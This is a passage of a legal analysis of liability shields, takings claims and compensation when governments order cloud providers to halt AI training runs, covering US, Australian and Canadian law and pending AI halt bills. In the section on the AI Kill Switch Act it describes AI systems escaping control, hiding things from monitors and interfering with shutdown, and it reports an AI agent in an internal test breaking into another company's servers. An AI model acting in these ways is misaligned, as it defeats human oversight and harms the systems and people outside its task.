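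Morris's first objection has since become stronger. In January 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down a federal rule that treated broadband companies as common carriers (*In re MCP No. 185*). It held that they offer an "information service" and so may not be classed as common carriers for that service. The Communications Act defines an information service as a capability for "storing, transforming, processing" information, among other things, which describes a rented cluster even better than an internet connection. The case was not about cloud computing, but a cloud provider would now struggle to show that section 1084(d) covers it, even if a customer were running an illegal betting business on its machines.

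A legislature can easily protect more kinds of companies. Wisconsin's version, also on FindLaw, covers common carriers and any state-regulated public utility, contract carrier or railroad, though it still applies only to gambling.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) contains a liability shield, a power to close facilities and a provision for compensation. Each applies in a different situation, so a provider may not be able to rely on all three.

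Subsection (a) lets the President, while the country is at war, order carriers to give priority to communications essential to national defence. A carrier that obeys is exempt from civil and criminal liability for giving that priority. If the Army needed a carrier's cable and a developer's data had to wait, the developer could not recover damages for the delay.

Subsection (d) lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. He may also let a government department use or control the facility, on payment of just compensation. Congress added these powers in January 1942. A congressional committee report explains that the military might need to close or take over wire facilities before there was time to negotiate contracts. An older power over radio stations, in subsection (c), requires only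 a national emergency.

Congress gave no immunity to a company that obeys an order to close, and the compensation clause in section 706 refers only to "use or control". Suppose the government took control of the 50,000 chips in the midnight example for 30 days and set compensation at their full rent of $90 million. If the provider thought that too little, it would receive 75 per cent, or $67.5 million, and could sue for the rest. If the government closed the facility instead, section 706 would not clearly entitle the provider to anything, and the provider would have to bring a takings claim. The clause does not provide for the developer in either case. A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $5,000.

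It is doubtful that section 706 covers data centres at all. The best argument that it does is that the Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services incidental to transmission, and data centres have many of these. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, Matthew Conaty warns that a President could use priority orders to slow the data centres behind websites he considers hostile. Conaty points out that neither "war" nor "carrier" has a settled meaning in subsection (a), and that the few court decisions, most of them a century old, defer heavily to the President.

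The arguments against are stronger. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) takes "carriers" to mean mobile and landline telephone companies, and the Sixth Circuit's ruling makes a wider meaning harder to defend. *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee that thought the section let the President shut down a network. The committee was not sure that he could order a smaller step, such as blocking one malicious signature, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. Laura West concludes that current law is wholly inadequate for isolating or shutting down computers, even after a massive cyberattack. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, said nobody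 had directly applied the section to the internet.

During a war, the President could perhaps close the communication lines into a data centre. The developer's engineers would lose access, but a training run with its data already on site could continue. To stop the computation, the government would need a court to treat the chips as part of a communications facility. It could argue that they qualify because cables carry signals between them, but by that reasoning almost any modern factory would qualify too.

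A bill from Representative Anna Eshoo would have closed the gaps in protection. According to her office's section-by-section summary, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, it would have protected anyone who complied with a section 706 order from civil and criminal liability, provided they restored service as soon as reasonably feasible. Providers and their customers would both have been entitled to just compensation for their losses and could have sued the government over the amount. An order would have lapsed after 48 hours unless three-fifths of each chamber of Congress approved it. The bill did not become law. Unlike any of the American statutes in this section, it combined immunity for the company with compensation for the customer.

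### Takedown laws

In copyright law, section 512(g) of title 17 generally protects an online service from liability for removing material in good faith because someone claims that it infringes copyright. But when the service stores a customer's material and removes it after a formal complaint, it keeps this protection only if it follows a set procedure for dealing with the customer.

1. The service promptly tells the customer about the removal.
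2. If the customer sends a counter-notice disputing the complaint, the service forwards it to the person who complained.
3. The service restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant first tells it that they have sued the customer.

Suppose a rival complained that a developer's saved model copied its code, and the provider blocked the file. The developer could send a counter-notice, and the provider would restore the file unless the rival sued within about two weeks. The provider would not have to decide who was right. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a complaint or counter-notice is liable for the damages it causes. A halt order could not use this procedure unchanged, because a government that feared a model was dangerous would not want the developer to be able to end the halt by sending a counter-notice.

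The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gives companies broader protection with fewer conditions. It gives websites and apps that host users' content 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. A platform is not liable for a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act does not require the platform to notify the person who posted the image, and it provides no counter-notice process. Omitting these steps makes sense for images that do lasting harm every hour they stay up, but it leaves a wrongly accused user with little leverage. A company that only rents out chips is unlikely to count as a covered platform.

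### Australia's emergency directions

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 expressly covers some cloud companies. It applies to data storage and processing assets that a commercial provider uses to serve government bodies, or to hold important data for operators of other critical infrastructure. Under amendments that Parliament passed in 2021 and widened in 2024, a minister can authorise an official to direct a company to do or not do something in response to a serious incident. This power is a last resort, and the minister must be satisfied, among other things, that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and that the direction is proportionate.

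A company that complies with a direction in good faith is not liable in an action for damages, and neither are its officers, employees and agents. This is the nearest foreign equivalent to a shield for the provider in the midnight example, because a direction to refrain from an act could include a direction to stop serving a customer. But there must be an incident that affects critical infrastructure or is about to, and a training run that officials merely consider risky probably doesn't qualify.

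The minister must normally consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose, but need not consult the customer. Decisions made under these emergency powers cannot be challenged through the usual statutory process for federal decisions, but the courts can still use their constitutional power to review whether a minister acted lawfully.

### Canada's frozen accounts and Bill C-8

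In February 2022, truck drivers and other protesters against Covid-19 rules blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings. The Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act on 14 February. The next day it ordered banks, insurers and payment companies to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the banned protests. Financial institutions froze roughly 280 accounts without court orders or warning to the customers. The government ended the emergency on 23 February.

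The order barred civil proceedings against an institution "for complying with this Order". It did not mention good faith or reasonable belief. It also left the banks to determine which customers it covered, though the police gave them names. A bank that froze the wrong person's account would therefore have had to argue that an honest mistake still counted as compliance.

The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the declaration of an emergency was unreasonable and that the financial order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against the declaration in January 2026. The banks' immunity came from the cabinet's order, not from the Emergencies Act, so a customer could argue that the immunity was invalid because the declaration behind the order was. A bank would reply that it had to obey the order while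 it was in force, and a court would probably sympathise. An express rule for invalid orders in the Emergencies Act would have avoided this problem, which has no equivalent under section 707 of the Defense Production Act.

The Emergencies Act requires the government to pay reasonable compensation to people who suffer loss from things done, or purportedly done, under the Act's emergency powers.

As the Canadian government introduced it in June 2025, Bill C-8 would let the industry minister order a telecommunications company to stop serving a named person if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to protect the telecommunications system. The minister could also forbid the company from disclosing the order. Nobody would be entitled to compensation from the government for the resulting financial losses.

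The telecommunications part of that bill has no clear equivalent of the banks' immunity. A company that obeyed an order would have a strong argument that the order excused its breach of contract, but it would have to make that argument in court and might not be free to show the customer the order. The bill is also aimed at telecommunications companies, so it probably wouldn't cover a business that only rents out computers.

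### The designs compared

| Law | Notice to the customer | Review | Immunity for the company | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gambling statute, 18 U.S.C. 1084(d) | Reasonable notice before disconnection | A court or agency can keep the service on or restore it | No damages or penalties for complying with the agency's notice | None |
| Section 706, priority orders | None required | No special procedure | Exempt from liability for giving priority in wartime | None stated |
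| Section 706, closing a wire facility | None required | No special procedure | None | Clear only where the government uses or controls the facility |
| US copyright takedown, 17 U.S.C. 512(g) | Prompt notice of the removal | Counter-notice; material returns in 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | Good-faith removal, if the company follows the procedure | Damages from anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts |
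| Take It Down Act | None required | No counter-notice | Good-faith removal, even of lawful material | None |
| Australia's 2018 Act, emergency directions | None required; the minister normally consults the company | Constitutional review by the courts | No damages for good-faith compliance | No set payment for lost business |
| Canada's 2022 financial order | None required | Federal Court, which ruled after the emergency had ended | No civil proceedings for complying | Reasonable compensation under the Emergencies Act |
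| Canada's Bill C-8, as introduced | None required; the minister can impose secrecy | Federal Court | No clear immunity from the customer's claim | Expressly excluded |

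## Claims against the government for a taking

Most laws that make companies disconnect customers give the customer no compensation. A developer that cannot recover from its provider would probably claim compensation from the government under the Fifth Amendment. Courts have usually rejected such claims when the government stopped a business from operating but did not take it over. A liability shield could strengthen the developer's claim, because barring the developer from suing the provider may itself destroy valuable property.

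### Suing the government, not the provider

The developer would sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, which lets that court hear claims for money against the federal government. The Act does not create a right to payment. According to *Piszel v. USA*, a decision of that court, a claimant must find that right elsewhere, such as in a contract, a statute or the Constitution. For a taking, the Fifth Amendment provides it.

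The developer has six years to sue. In the Federal Circuit's *Campbell v. United States* (2019), people with injury claims against General Motors missed that deadline for their main claim, that the government had coerced the company during its bankruptcy. A less obvious obstacle is section 1500 of title 28, which bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case if the plaintiff already has a suit on the same facts pending against the government in another court. A developer that sued first in district court to lift the halt would normally have to finish that case before seeking compensation. It can avoid the problem by filing the compensation claim first, but few companies would think to do that right after a shutdown.

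The provider cannot be a defendant in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims only against the United States. The developer could argue in another court that the provider acted as the government when it carried out the order, since judges sometimes treat private conduct as government action if the government compelled it. This argument would gain the developer little, because the civil rights law in *Hatteras* does not normally cover federal action, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to let a prisoner claim damages for a constitutional violation from a company that ran a halfway house for the federal government. If a court did treat the provider as the government's agent, the government would be more likely than the provider to have to pay.

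### What the developer owns

The developer's most valuable property in a halt is usually its contract for computing. The Supreme Court has long accepted that a contract right is property, but the right covers only what the contract promises. A developer on AWS's standard terms, which let AWS suspend it to avoid liability, would struggle to show that it had a right to computing during a halt.

The developer also owns its saved model. Courts would probably treat the unreleased weights as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. If an agency made the provider hand over a copy of the model and then used it, the developer would have a strong takings claim.

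An agency is more likely to tell the provider to keep the files locked. Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinion Summary Jenkins v. United States* (2023) describes a similar case, in which the government placed a "hold" on a drug defendant's vehicles at a private impound lot. The hold gave the government control over the vehicles and prevented the lot from selling them. According to a passage on inversecondemnation, a property law blog, the appeals court held that the police power could protect the government from paying for the initial seizure, but not for keeping the property after the need for it had ended. An agency that locked a model during an investigation should therefore release it promptly when the investigation ends.

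The developer would have a weaker claim if the model merely lost value in the meantime. The Federal Circuit rejected a claim by AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler whose goods the government had seized as evidence against someone else. The goods became worthless during the case, and prosecutors never introduced them in evidence. A new model can also lose much of its commercial value in a few months, as competitors release better ones.

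The third kind of property is the chips, which normally belong to the provider.

### Taking possession

A taking is clearest when the government takes physical control of property. In 1943 the U.S. government seized and ran a coal mine to avert a national strike. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the seizure was a taking even though it was temporary, and the owner recovered the part of its operating losses that government management had caused.

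A much smaller intrusion can also be a taking. A California rule let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that the rule was a physical taking because it deprived farmers of their right to keep people out.

An ordinary halt order restricts what the provider and developer may do with their property, but nobody enters the data centre or uses the chips. Courts treat restrictions on use more leniently. If federal engineers took over the cluster's administrator accounts or ran their own tests on it, the government would be using the machines, and *Pewee* would be a much better precedent.

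### Restrictions on use

A regulation can also be a taking if it goes too far. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking without further inquiry. It is unclear whether this holding covers a computing contract. The Federal Circuit noted in *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014) that other courts apply *Lucas* only to land. The Federal Circuit itself had applied it to chickens and barges, but had never decided whether it covers contract rights.

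A takings claim over a temporary halt would probably fail the *Lucas* test. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the agency had barred landowners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended.

Most regulatory claims therefore depend on the three factors in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978).

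1. Economic impact. Suppose the developer has a five-year contract. A 30-day halt removes about 1.6% of the computing it bought. The developer would ask the court to consider only the interrupted training run, but courts compare the value lost with the value that remains in the whole property. An 18-month halt would remove 30% of the contract, and *Tahoe-Sierra* suggests special scepticism about restrictions that last more than a year.

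2. Reasonable expectations when investing. The date of the contract matters here as it does for impracticability. A developer that signed before the June 2026 order to Anthropic has a stronger case than one that signed afterwards.

3. The character of the government's action. It helps the developer if the order singles out one company to bear a cost for everyone's benefit. It helps the government if the order prevents serious harm.

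The government might also compare a dangerous training run to a nuisance, such as a factory that poisons its neighbours' water. An owner cannot claim compensation for losing the right to commit a nuisance, because the owner never had that right. The comparison would be persuasive if the model had already attacked other companies' systems, but it is weaker if the government is only predicting what an unfinished model might do.

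Under these factors, a halt of a few weeks backed by credible evidence of danger is probably not a taking, but a halt of a year or more against one developer could be.

### A steel contract that the government ended

A developer would also have to deal with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), which concerned a customer in nearly the same position. Omnia had the right to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate cheaply from the Allegheny Steel Company, for delivery in 1918. In October 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire output for 1918, told the company not to perform Omnia's contract, and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia said it had lost $990,000.

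The Court agreed that the contract was property, but held that the government had not taken it. The government had acquired steel from Allegheny, but not Omnia's right to buy steel at a low price, and it could not have enforced that right. The contract was "not appropriated but ended". Justice Sutherland warned that the government would otherwise owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts, because it had taken over railways, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

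A year later, a customer won in *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924). The company had ordered a cargo ship for $831,630 and had paid $419,500 when the government requisitioned the unfinished ship. The government ordered the builder to complete it under the existing specifications and paid only the remaining instalments. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court held that the government had taken the customer's place and so had taken the contract. The government had also promised to indemnify the builder against claims by its former customers.

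*Brooks-Scanlon* would support a claim if the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to take over the developer's computing reservation at the developer's price, with credit for money the developer had paid in advance. If the Pentagon instead used the Act to place its own order at its own price, the developer would be in Omnia's position. A simple halt is also closer to *Omnia*, because the government acquires nothing under the contract.

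*Brooks-Scanlon* also limits what a developer would receive if it won its claim. Compensation would be the amount a willing buyer would have paid for the contract, given its risks. In the earlier example, replacement machines cost $72 million more than the contract price for the month, so a buyer would pay at most $72 million to take over the 30 days of computing. Compensation would not be based on the $2 billion in profits the developer hoped to make from its new model. If the market price had fallen below the contract price, the lost month might be worth nothing.

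### The wartime closure of gold mines

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is closer to a halt than *Omnia* is, because the government only wanted a business to stop, whereas in *Omnia* it wanted the steel.

The War Production Board issued Order L-208 on 8 October 1942. It gave most gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The Board wanted to free workers and equipment for copper mines. Small mines were exempt, and owners could appeal if the order caused them unreasonable hardship. The Board revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

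Six mining companies won in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court reversed. The government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and it had no need for the gold. The Court regarded the order as a temporary regulation of scarce resources. It was reluctant to compensate for lost income in wartime, when other people were losing their lives. The government had estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million.

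Justice Harlan dissented. He wrote that L-208 was the only wartime order that by its terms closed a lawful, productive industry, and that the government had got all it wanted from the mines, "their complete immobilization". If officials had seized the mines and left them idle, the owners would have received compensation. He saw no reason why compensation should depend on whether the government planted an American flag on the premises.

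A halt resembles the closure of the gold mines in the ways that mattered most to the majority. In both cases, the government leaves the owner in possession and has no use for what the business produces. A halt would probably be much shorter than the mines' 33 months. A government that stops a dangerous training run can also say it is preventing harm, whereas nobody thought gold mining was dangerous to the public.

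Two differences help the developer. The Court relied heavily on the war, and a halt in December 2026 would be in peacetime. L-208 also applied to a whole industry, while a halt order may name one company. Harlan's argument fits a halt very well, since the government only wants the machines switched off, but it was a dissent. The precedent still favours the government, and a developer would need an unusually long or poorly justified halt to overcome it.

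The litigation also bears on whether the Defense Production Act authorises halts. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones of the Court of Claims conceded that the wartime allocation statute did not authorise the part of the order that directly closed the mines. He would still have ruled for the government, because another part validly banned the mines from using scarce materials, which would have closed them anyway. His concession weakens an agency's argument that a halt is an allocation, since an order to leave chips idle is much closer to the direct closure than to the ban on materials.

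### When the government acts through another company

The government could argue that it took nothing from the developer because the provider switched off the machines. The developer could cite *A & D Auto Sales* in response. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, General Motors and Chrysler needed federal loans to survive. The government allegedly required them to drop many of their dealers to get the money, and the dealers sued the government for taking their franchises.

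The Federal Circuit held that the government can be liable for what a third party does to the plaintiff's property. If the plaintiff's loss was only a side effect of the government's action, as in *Omnia*, there is normally no taking. If the government intended the loss, it may be liable for coercing the third party, but not for merely persuading it. The court contrasted two earlier cases. In one, the United States had coerced the newly liberated Philippines into banning the export of surplus military equipment. In the other, it had only offered California an incentive, by making federal grants conditional on a ban on selling cigarettes to minors.

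A formal halt order should easily satisfy the coercion requirement because it is a command with penalties. The developer could also distinguish *Omnia* on the ground that its loss is the purpose of the order. An 11 p.m. telephone call is harder to classify, as is Hegseth's threat to stop buying from companies that dealt with Anthropic. A court would ask, among other things, whether the government insisted on the result, whether it targeted the plaintiff, and whether the company could have survived without the government's money. Hegseth did insist, and he named Anthropic, but Google and Amazon would survive without military contracts.

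The 2014 ruling only let the dealers continue their case, and they eventually lost. Chrysler had ended 789 franchises. After a full trial, the Court of Federal Claims held in 2019 that the government had not coerced Chrysler and that the dealers had not proved any loss. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in 2020 solely because the dealers had not proved a loss. Without federal money, Chrysler would have gone into liquidation, and the dealers could not show that their franchises would then have been worth anything. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 13 December 2021, according to *High Court Won't Decide Whether Dealers Are Entitled To Compensation After Bailout* (Mealey's, 2021).

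A developer would therefore have to prove what its contract would have been worth without the order. That should be easier for computing that has a market price than for a Chrysler franchise. But the contract might have been worth very little if the developer was about to run out of money, or if the provider was already entitled to suspend the developer for breaking a security rule.

### If the developer can still sue the provider

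Anthony Piszel became chief financial officer of the mortgage company Freddie Mac in 2006. His contract promised him severance if the company dismissed him without cause. In September 2008, the company's federal regulator told it to dismiss him and not to pay the severance. Piszel valued the lost benefits at more than $7 million. He sued the government in August 2014, when it was too late to sue Freddie Mac.

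In *Piszel v. United States* (2016), the Federal Circuit accepted that Piszel's contract with Freddie Mac was property, even though he had chosen to work in a heavily regulated industry. It also held that he did not have to sue Freddie Mac before suing the government. But he lost because the government's instruction left him the right to sue Freddie Mac for breach of contract.

The court reasoned that a contract gives each side a right to performance or to damages. A government that prevents performance has taken the contract right only if it also substantially takes away the right to damages. A developer with a good claim for damages against its provider would therefore lose a takings claim against the government, even if the provider had only obeyed the government.

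Piszel replied that his claim against Freddie Mac was worthless because the company would have pleaded impossibility, the older name for impracticability. The court did not decide whether a government order that gives the other party this defence can be a taking, though it noted that *Omnia* suggests it cannot. The court also doubted that the defence would have worked, because the order might not have covered Piszel's payments, Freddie Mac could have asked for permission to pay him, and the company might have accepted the risk of regulation.

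The Cato Institute's *Piszel v. United States* criticises this result. The institute, a libertarian research group, objects that the government escapes liability for its own deliberate act because the victim might be able to sue someone else. The objection is strong, particularly when that other party had no choice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the decision still binds the Court of Federal Claims.

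*Piszel* could leave a developer without compensation. If impracticability excuses the provider, the developer cannot recover damages from it. The government can then argue under *Omnia* that it ended the contract without taking it.

### Can a shield create a claim against the government?

A law that bars a developer from suing its provider should help the developer's taking claim against the government if that claim would otherwise fail because the developer could still sue the provider. Suppose Congress passed a halt statute in 2027 that barred all claims against providers that complied, and an agency used it to stop a developer that had signed its contract in 2025. The developer would have lost both its computing and its right to damages from the provider, which is what *Piszel* requires, so the government could have to pay compensation.

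How well this works depends on what protects the provider.

| What happens to the claim against the provider | Likely effect on the claim against the government |
|---|---|
| The developer can still win it | No taking, under *Piszel* |
| The contract allowed the suspension | No taking, because the developer had no right to the service |
| Impracticability defeats it | Unsettled, but *Omnia* favours the government |
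| An immunity older than the contract bars it | Weak, because the developer bought its contract subject to that law |
| An immunity passed after the contract bars it | The developer's best case |
| The government indemnifies the provider | Probably no taking, because the developer can still sue the provider |

The fourth row covers section 707 of the Defense Production Act and the shields in IEEPA, which are decades older than any AI computing contract. Bankruptcy law had always allowed a bankrupt carmaker to drop its dealers, but the car dealers objected to the government's demands in 2009, and the court agreed that the older law did not defeat their property right. A developer could likewise argue that it objects to the halt order, not the old immunity. That would preserve its property right, but the developer would still need to explain why its case differs from *Omnia* and *Central Eureka*.

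The government would rely on *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Congress had capped the nuclear industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million, and people who lived near planned reactors challenged the cap. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because nobody has a vested right to keep a common-law rule unchanged. On this view, Congress can abolish a claim against a cloud provider just as it can limit a claim against a power company.

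*Duke Power* gives the government only limited support. The residents had no contracts, and no accident had yet harmed them. Congress had also given them something in return, including a guaranteed fund and a commitment to take further action after a disaster. A halt statute that only barred the developer's claim would offer no substitute. The Court also noted that anyone who suffered a taking could still sue under the Tucker Act, so the decision does not show that the government can abolish claims without paying.

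*Dames & Moore*, the case about American companies' claims against Iran, gives the government a second argument. The President had suspended those claims and cancelled court orders that froze Iranian assets for the companies' benefit. The Court held that cancelling the orders was not a taking, because the companies had obtained them under a government licence that made them revocable. By the same reasoning, a developer whose contract or licence is expressly subject to a halt has little property for the government to take. But the Court did not decide whether suspending the claims themselves was a taking, saying that the question was premature and that the Court of Claims could hear it later. The American hostages, whom the settlement with Iran had prevented from suing, brought a similar claim and lost in *Belk v. United States* (1988).

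If Congress passes the immunity after the developer signs its contract, the developer has the better argument that *Piszel* does not bar its claim. But the claim would still have to satisfy the *Penn Central* factors, and a claim over a short halt would probably fail. The claim would be strongest if Congress granted immunity after the shutdown, because the developer would already have had a claim for breach of contract. Congress gave telephone companies this kind of retroactive immunity in 2008. It could avoid most of the uncertainty by providing for compensation in the statute.

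### Unlawful orders

The government has traditionally argued that an unauthorised act cannot be a taking, because an official who exceeds the law does not act for the government. In *Central Eureka*, the Supreme Court remarked that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, but an injunction would not compensate the developer for the weeks it had lost.

*Darby Development Co. v. United States* has weakened the government's argument. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned landlords from evicting many tenants for not paying rent. The Supreme Court blocked the ban in 2021 because the agency had probably exceeded its powers. Darby and 37 other property owners then sued for compensation, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Landlords Lawsuit Over Eviction Ban to Move Forward* (2025). The trial court dismissed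 their case in May 2022.

A divided Federal Circuit revived the landlords' takings claim over the CDC's eviction moratorium in August 2024. As Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium* reports, the court agreed with the landlords that the ban was a physical taking because it forced them to keep tenants they wanted to remove. It also held that the CDC's mistake about its powers did not defeat the claim. An act can count as authorised if officials were doing their normal job and trying in good faith to apply a statute, even if they misread it.

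Judge Dyk, who wrote both *A & D Auto Sales* and *Piszel*, dissented. A dissent quoted in inversecondemnation's *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* argues that the Supreme Court has consistently refused to hold the government liable for takings by officials who lacked authority. The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case on 6 June 2025 (*Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, 2025). The U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to extend the government's deadline for seeking review to 3 November. The government then gave up the attempt, according to Poist's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (2025), an article for a landlords' association, and the case returned to the trial court.

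*Darby* would help a developer if an agency sincerely but wrongly believed that Title I of the Defense Production Act authorised a halt. It would help less with an order like Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, which is hard to describe as a good-faith attempt to apply a statute because the government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. *Darby* also involved a physical intrusion, so a developer that wins on authority still has to show that a restriction on computing went too far.

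If the order is invalid, the developer's lawyers have reason to make conflicting arguments. They would want to argue that the order was plainly unlawful, and so did not excuse the provider's shutdown, but also that it was close enough to lawful to count as an official act of the government. A finding that the provider had no excuse would also preserve the developer's right to damages from the provider, which under *Piszel* could defeat the claim against the government.

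### The provider's claim for idle machines

The provider could sue too, for the fees it loses during a halt. Unlike the developer, it owns the idle machines, so it could base its claim on them as well as on its contract.

*Central Eureka* is an even closer precedent for the provider than for the developer. Like the provider, the mining companies owned the plant, and they made the same claim, that the government had taken their right to use it while the order lasted. They received no compensation, even though the order lasted nearly three years. A provider would need to show why it should be compensated for a 30-day halt, after which it would still have its chips.

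The strength of the provider's takings claim depends on what the order requires. If the order only forbids the provider to serve one developer, the provider can rent the chips to someone else, subject to its duty to resume the contract later, so its loss would be small. If the order requires the machines to stay off, the loss is larger and the provider has a better argument under *Penn Central*. If federal officials take control of the cluster, the provider can rely on *Pewee*. An agency that wants to avoid paying therefore has a reason to leave the provider's staff in charge, even if federal engineers would do the job more safely.

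A provider with a relevant government contract may have to sue under that contract rather than for a taking. In *A & D Auto Sales*, the court suggested that General Motors and Chrysler might have no taking claim of their own, because their loan agreements already defined their rights against the government. The same could apply to a cloud company whose federal contract specified what would happen if the government asked it to suspend a customer.

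The provider also has to show that the government caused the loss. In *United States v. Carver* (1929), shipowners claimed compensation after the government's Shipping Board intervened and they lost a contract to carry ore. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because the shipowners' own acts had made the contract impossible to perform. A provider that suspends a developer after a telephone call, without asking for an order, could lose for the same reason. A provider that switches off more accelerators than the order covers could also lose, at least on its claim for the fees from the extra machines.

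## What a halt law's shield would have to say

Congress could settle most of these disputes in the halt statute by specifying which companies it protects, which claims it bars and who pays. The *AI Kill Switch Act* does none of this, and it might not even let the government order a cloud provider to stop a training run.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act could reach

The House of Representatives bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security send orders only to a "covered entity", which is a company that meets three conditions. It must operate a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered AI system is one that took more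 than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices.

A provider that hosts a developer's model could meet all three conditions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell access to Claude and arguably operate it too. If one of them earned $500 million from Claude last year, the Secretary could order that company to stop. A provider that only rents out computers does not offer the model to anyone, and it earns rent rather than revenue from the model. The government could call a cluster "a system that incorporates" the model running on it, but would still have to show that the provider makes that model available to third parties.

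A model in training is probably outside the bill, since no third party can use it and it has earned nothing. The revenue test might also exclude finished models. If the test applies to each model separately, a model released in January 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, and the Secretary could not order anyone to shut it down until 2028. By then its developer would probably have replaced it. A court might avoid that result by treating a developer's whole family of models as one technology, but Congress should write that definition into the bill.

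The Secretary also cannot act until a "covered incident" has occurred. The system must have escaped control, hidden something from its monitors, interfered with a shutdown, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured tests do not count. So officials could not stop a training run merely because they expected it to produce a dangerous model.

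According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents. One led to the June order to Anthropic. In the other, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither incident fits the bill's text easily. In the first, Fable 5's safeguards had a weakness, but no one had lost control of the model. The second began in an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The government could answer that the test ended once the agent reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The government would still have to explain how an unreleased model meets the revenue test.

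The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. A Secretary could try to use these updates to add providers and models in training. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves how far such a power extends, and a rule that stretched "operates" to cover renting out computers would invite a lawsuit, so Congress should name providers in the statute.

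A company that defies an emergency order risks a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. The developer in the worked example pays $6 million a day, so a provider covered by the bill would have a strong financial reason to obey. But the bill doesn't protect the provider if the developer sues, or compensate it for the idle machines. One clause forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but it limits only what the government can do. According to Broadband Breakfast, the version introduced on 23 July has the same thresholds and penalties.

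Only the company that receives the order can use the bill's appeal procedure. That company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order stays in force during both, and the request to reconsider fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. If the Secretary ordered Amazon to stop hosting Claude, Anthropic would have no express right to appeal, although it would have the most to lose. It could try an ordinary lawsuit, but the government would probably argue that Congress meant the special procedure to be the only one.

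### Other halt bills

The Sanders–Casar bill would make developers submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. Sanders and Casar propose the "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Their one-page summary mentions no shield or compensation, though a document that short could easily omit them. A cloud provider cannot test whether a customer's model deceives people. It would need protection both for cutting a customer off and for continuing to serve one, such as a right to rely on the new department's list of approved projects.

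The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. A provider that had sold capacity in an unfinished building would miss its delivery date. A shield that covers only "suspension" would not help that provider, because it would not have switched off a customer.

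Targeted News Service reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr.'s *AI Emergency Button Act* would require developers to install a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill and to an executive order by California's governor. A federal shield should therefore specify whether it covers state orders. It probably should not, because if it did, one state could cancel cloud contracts across the country without paying for it.

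### The form of the order

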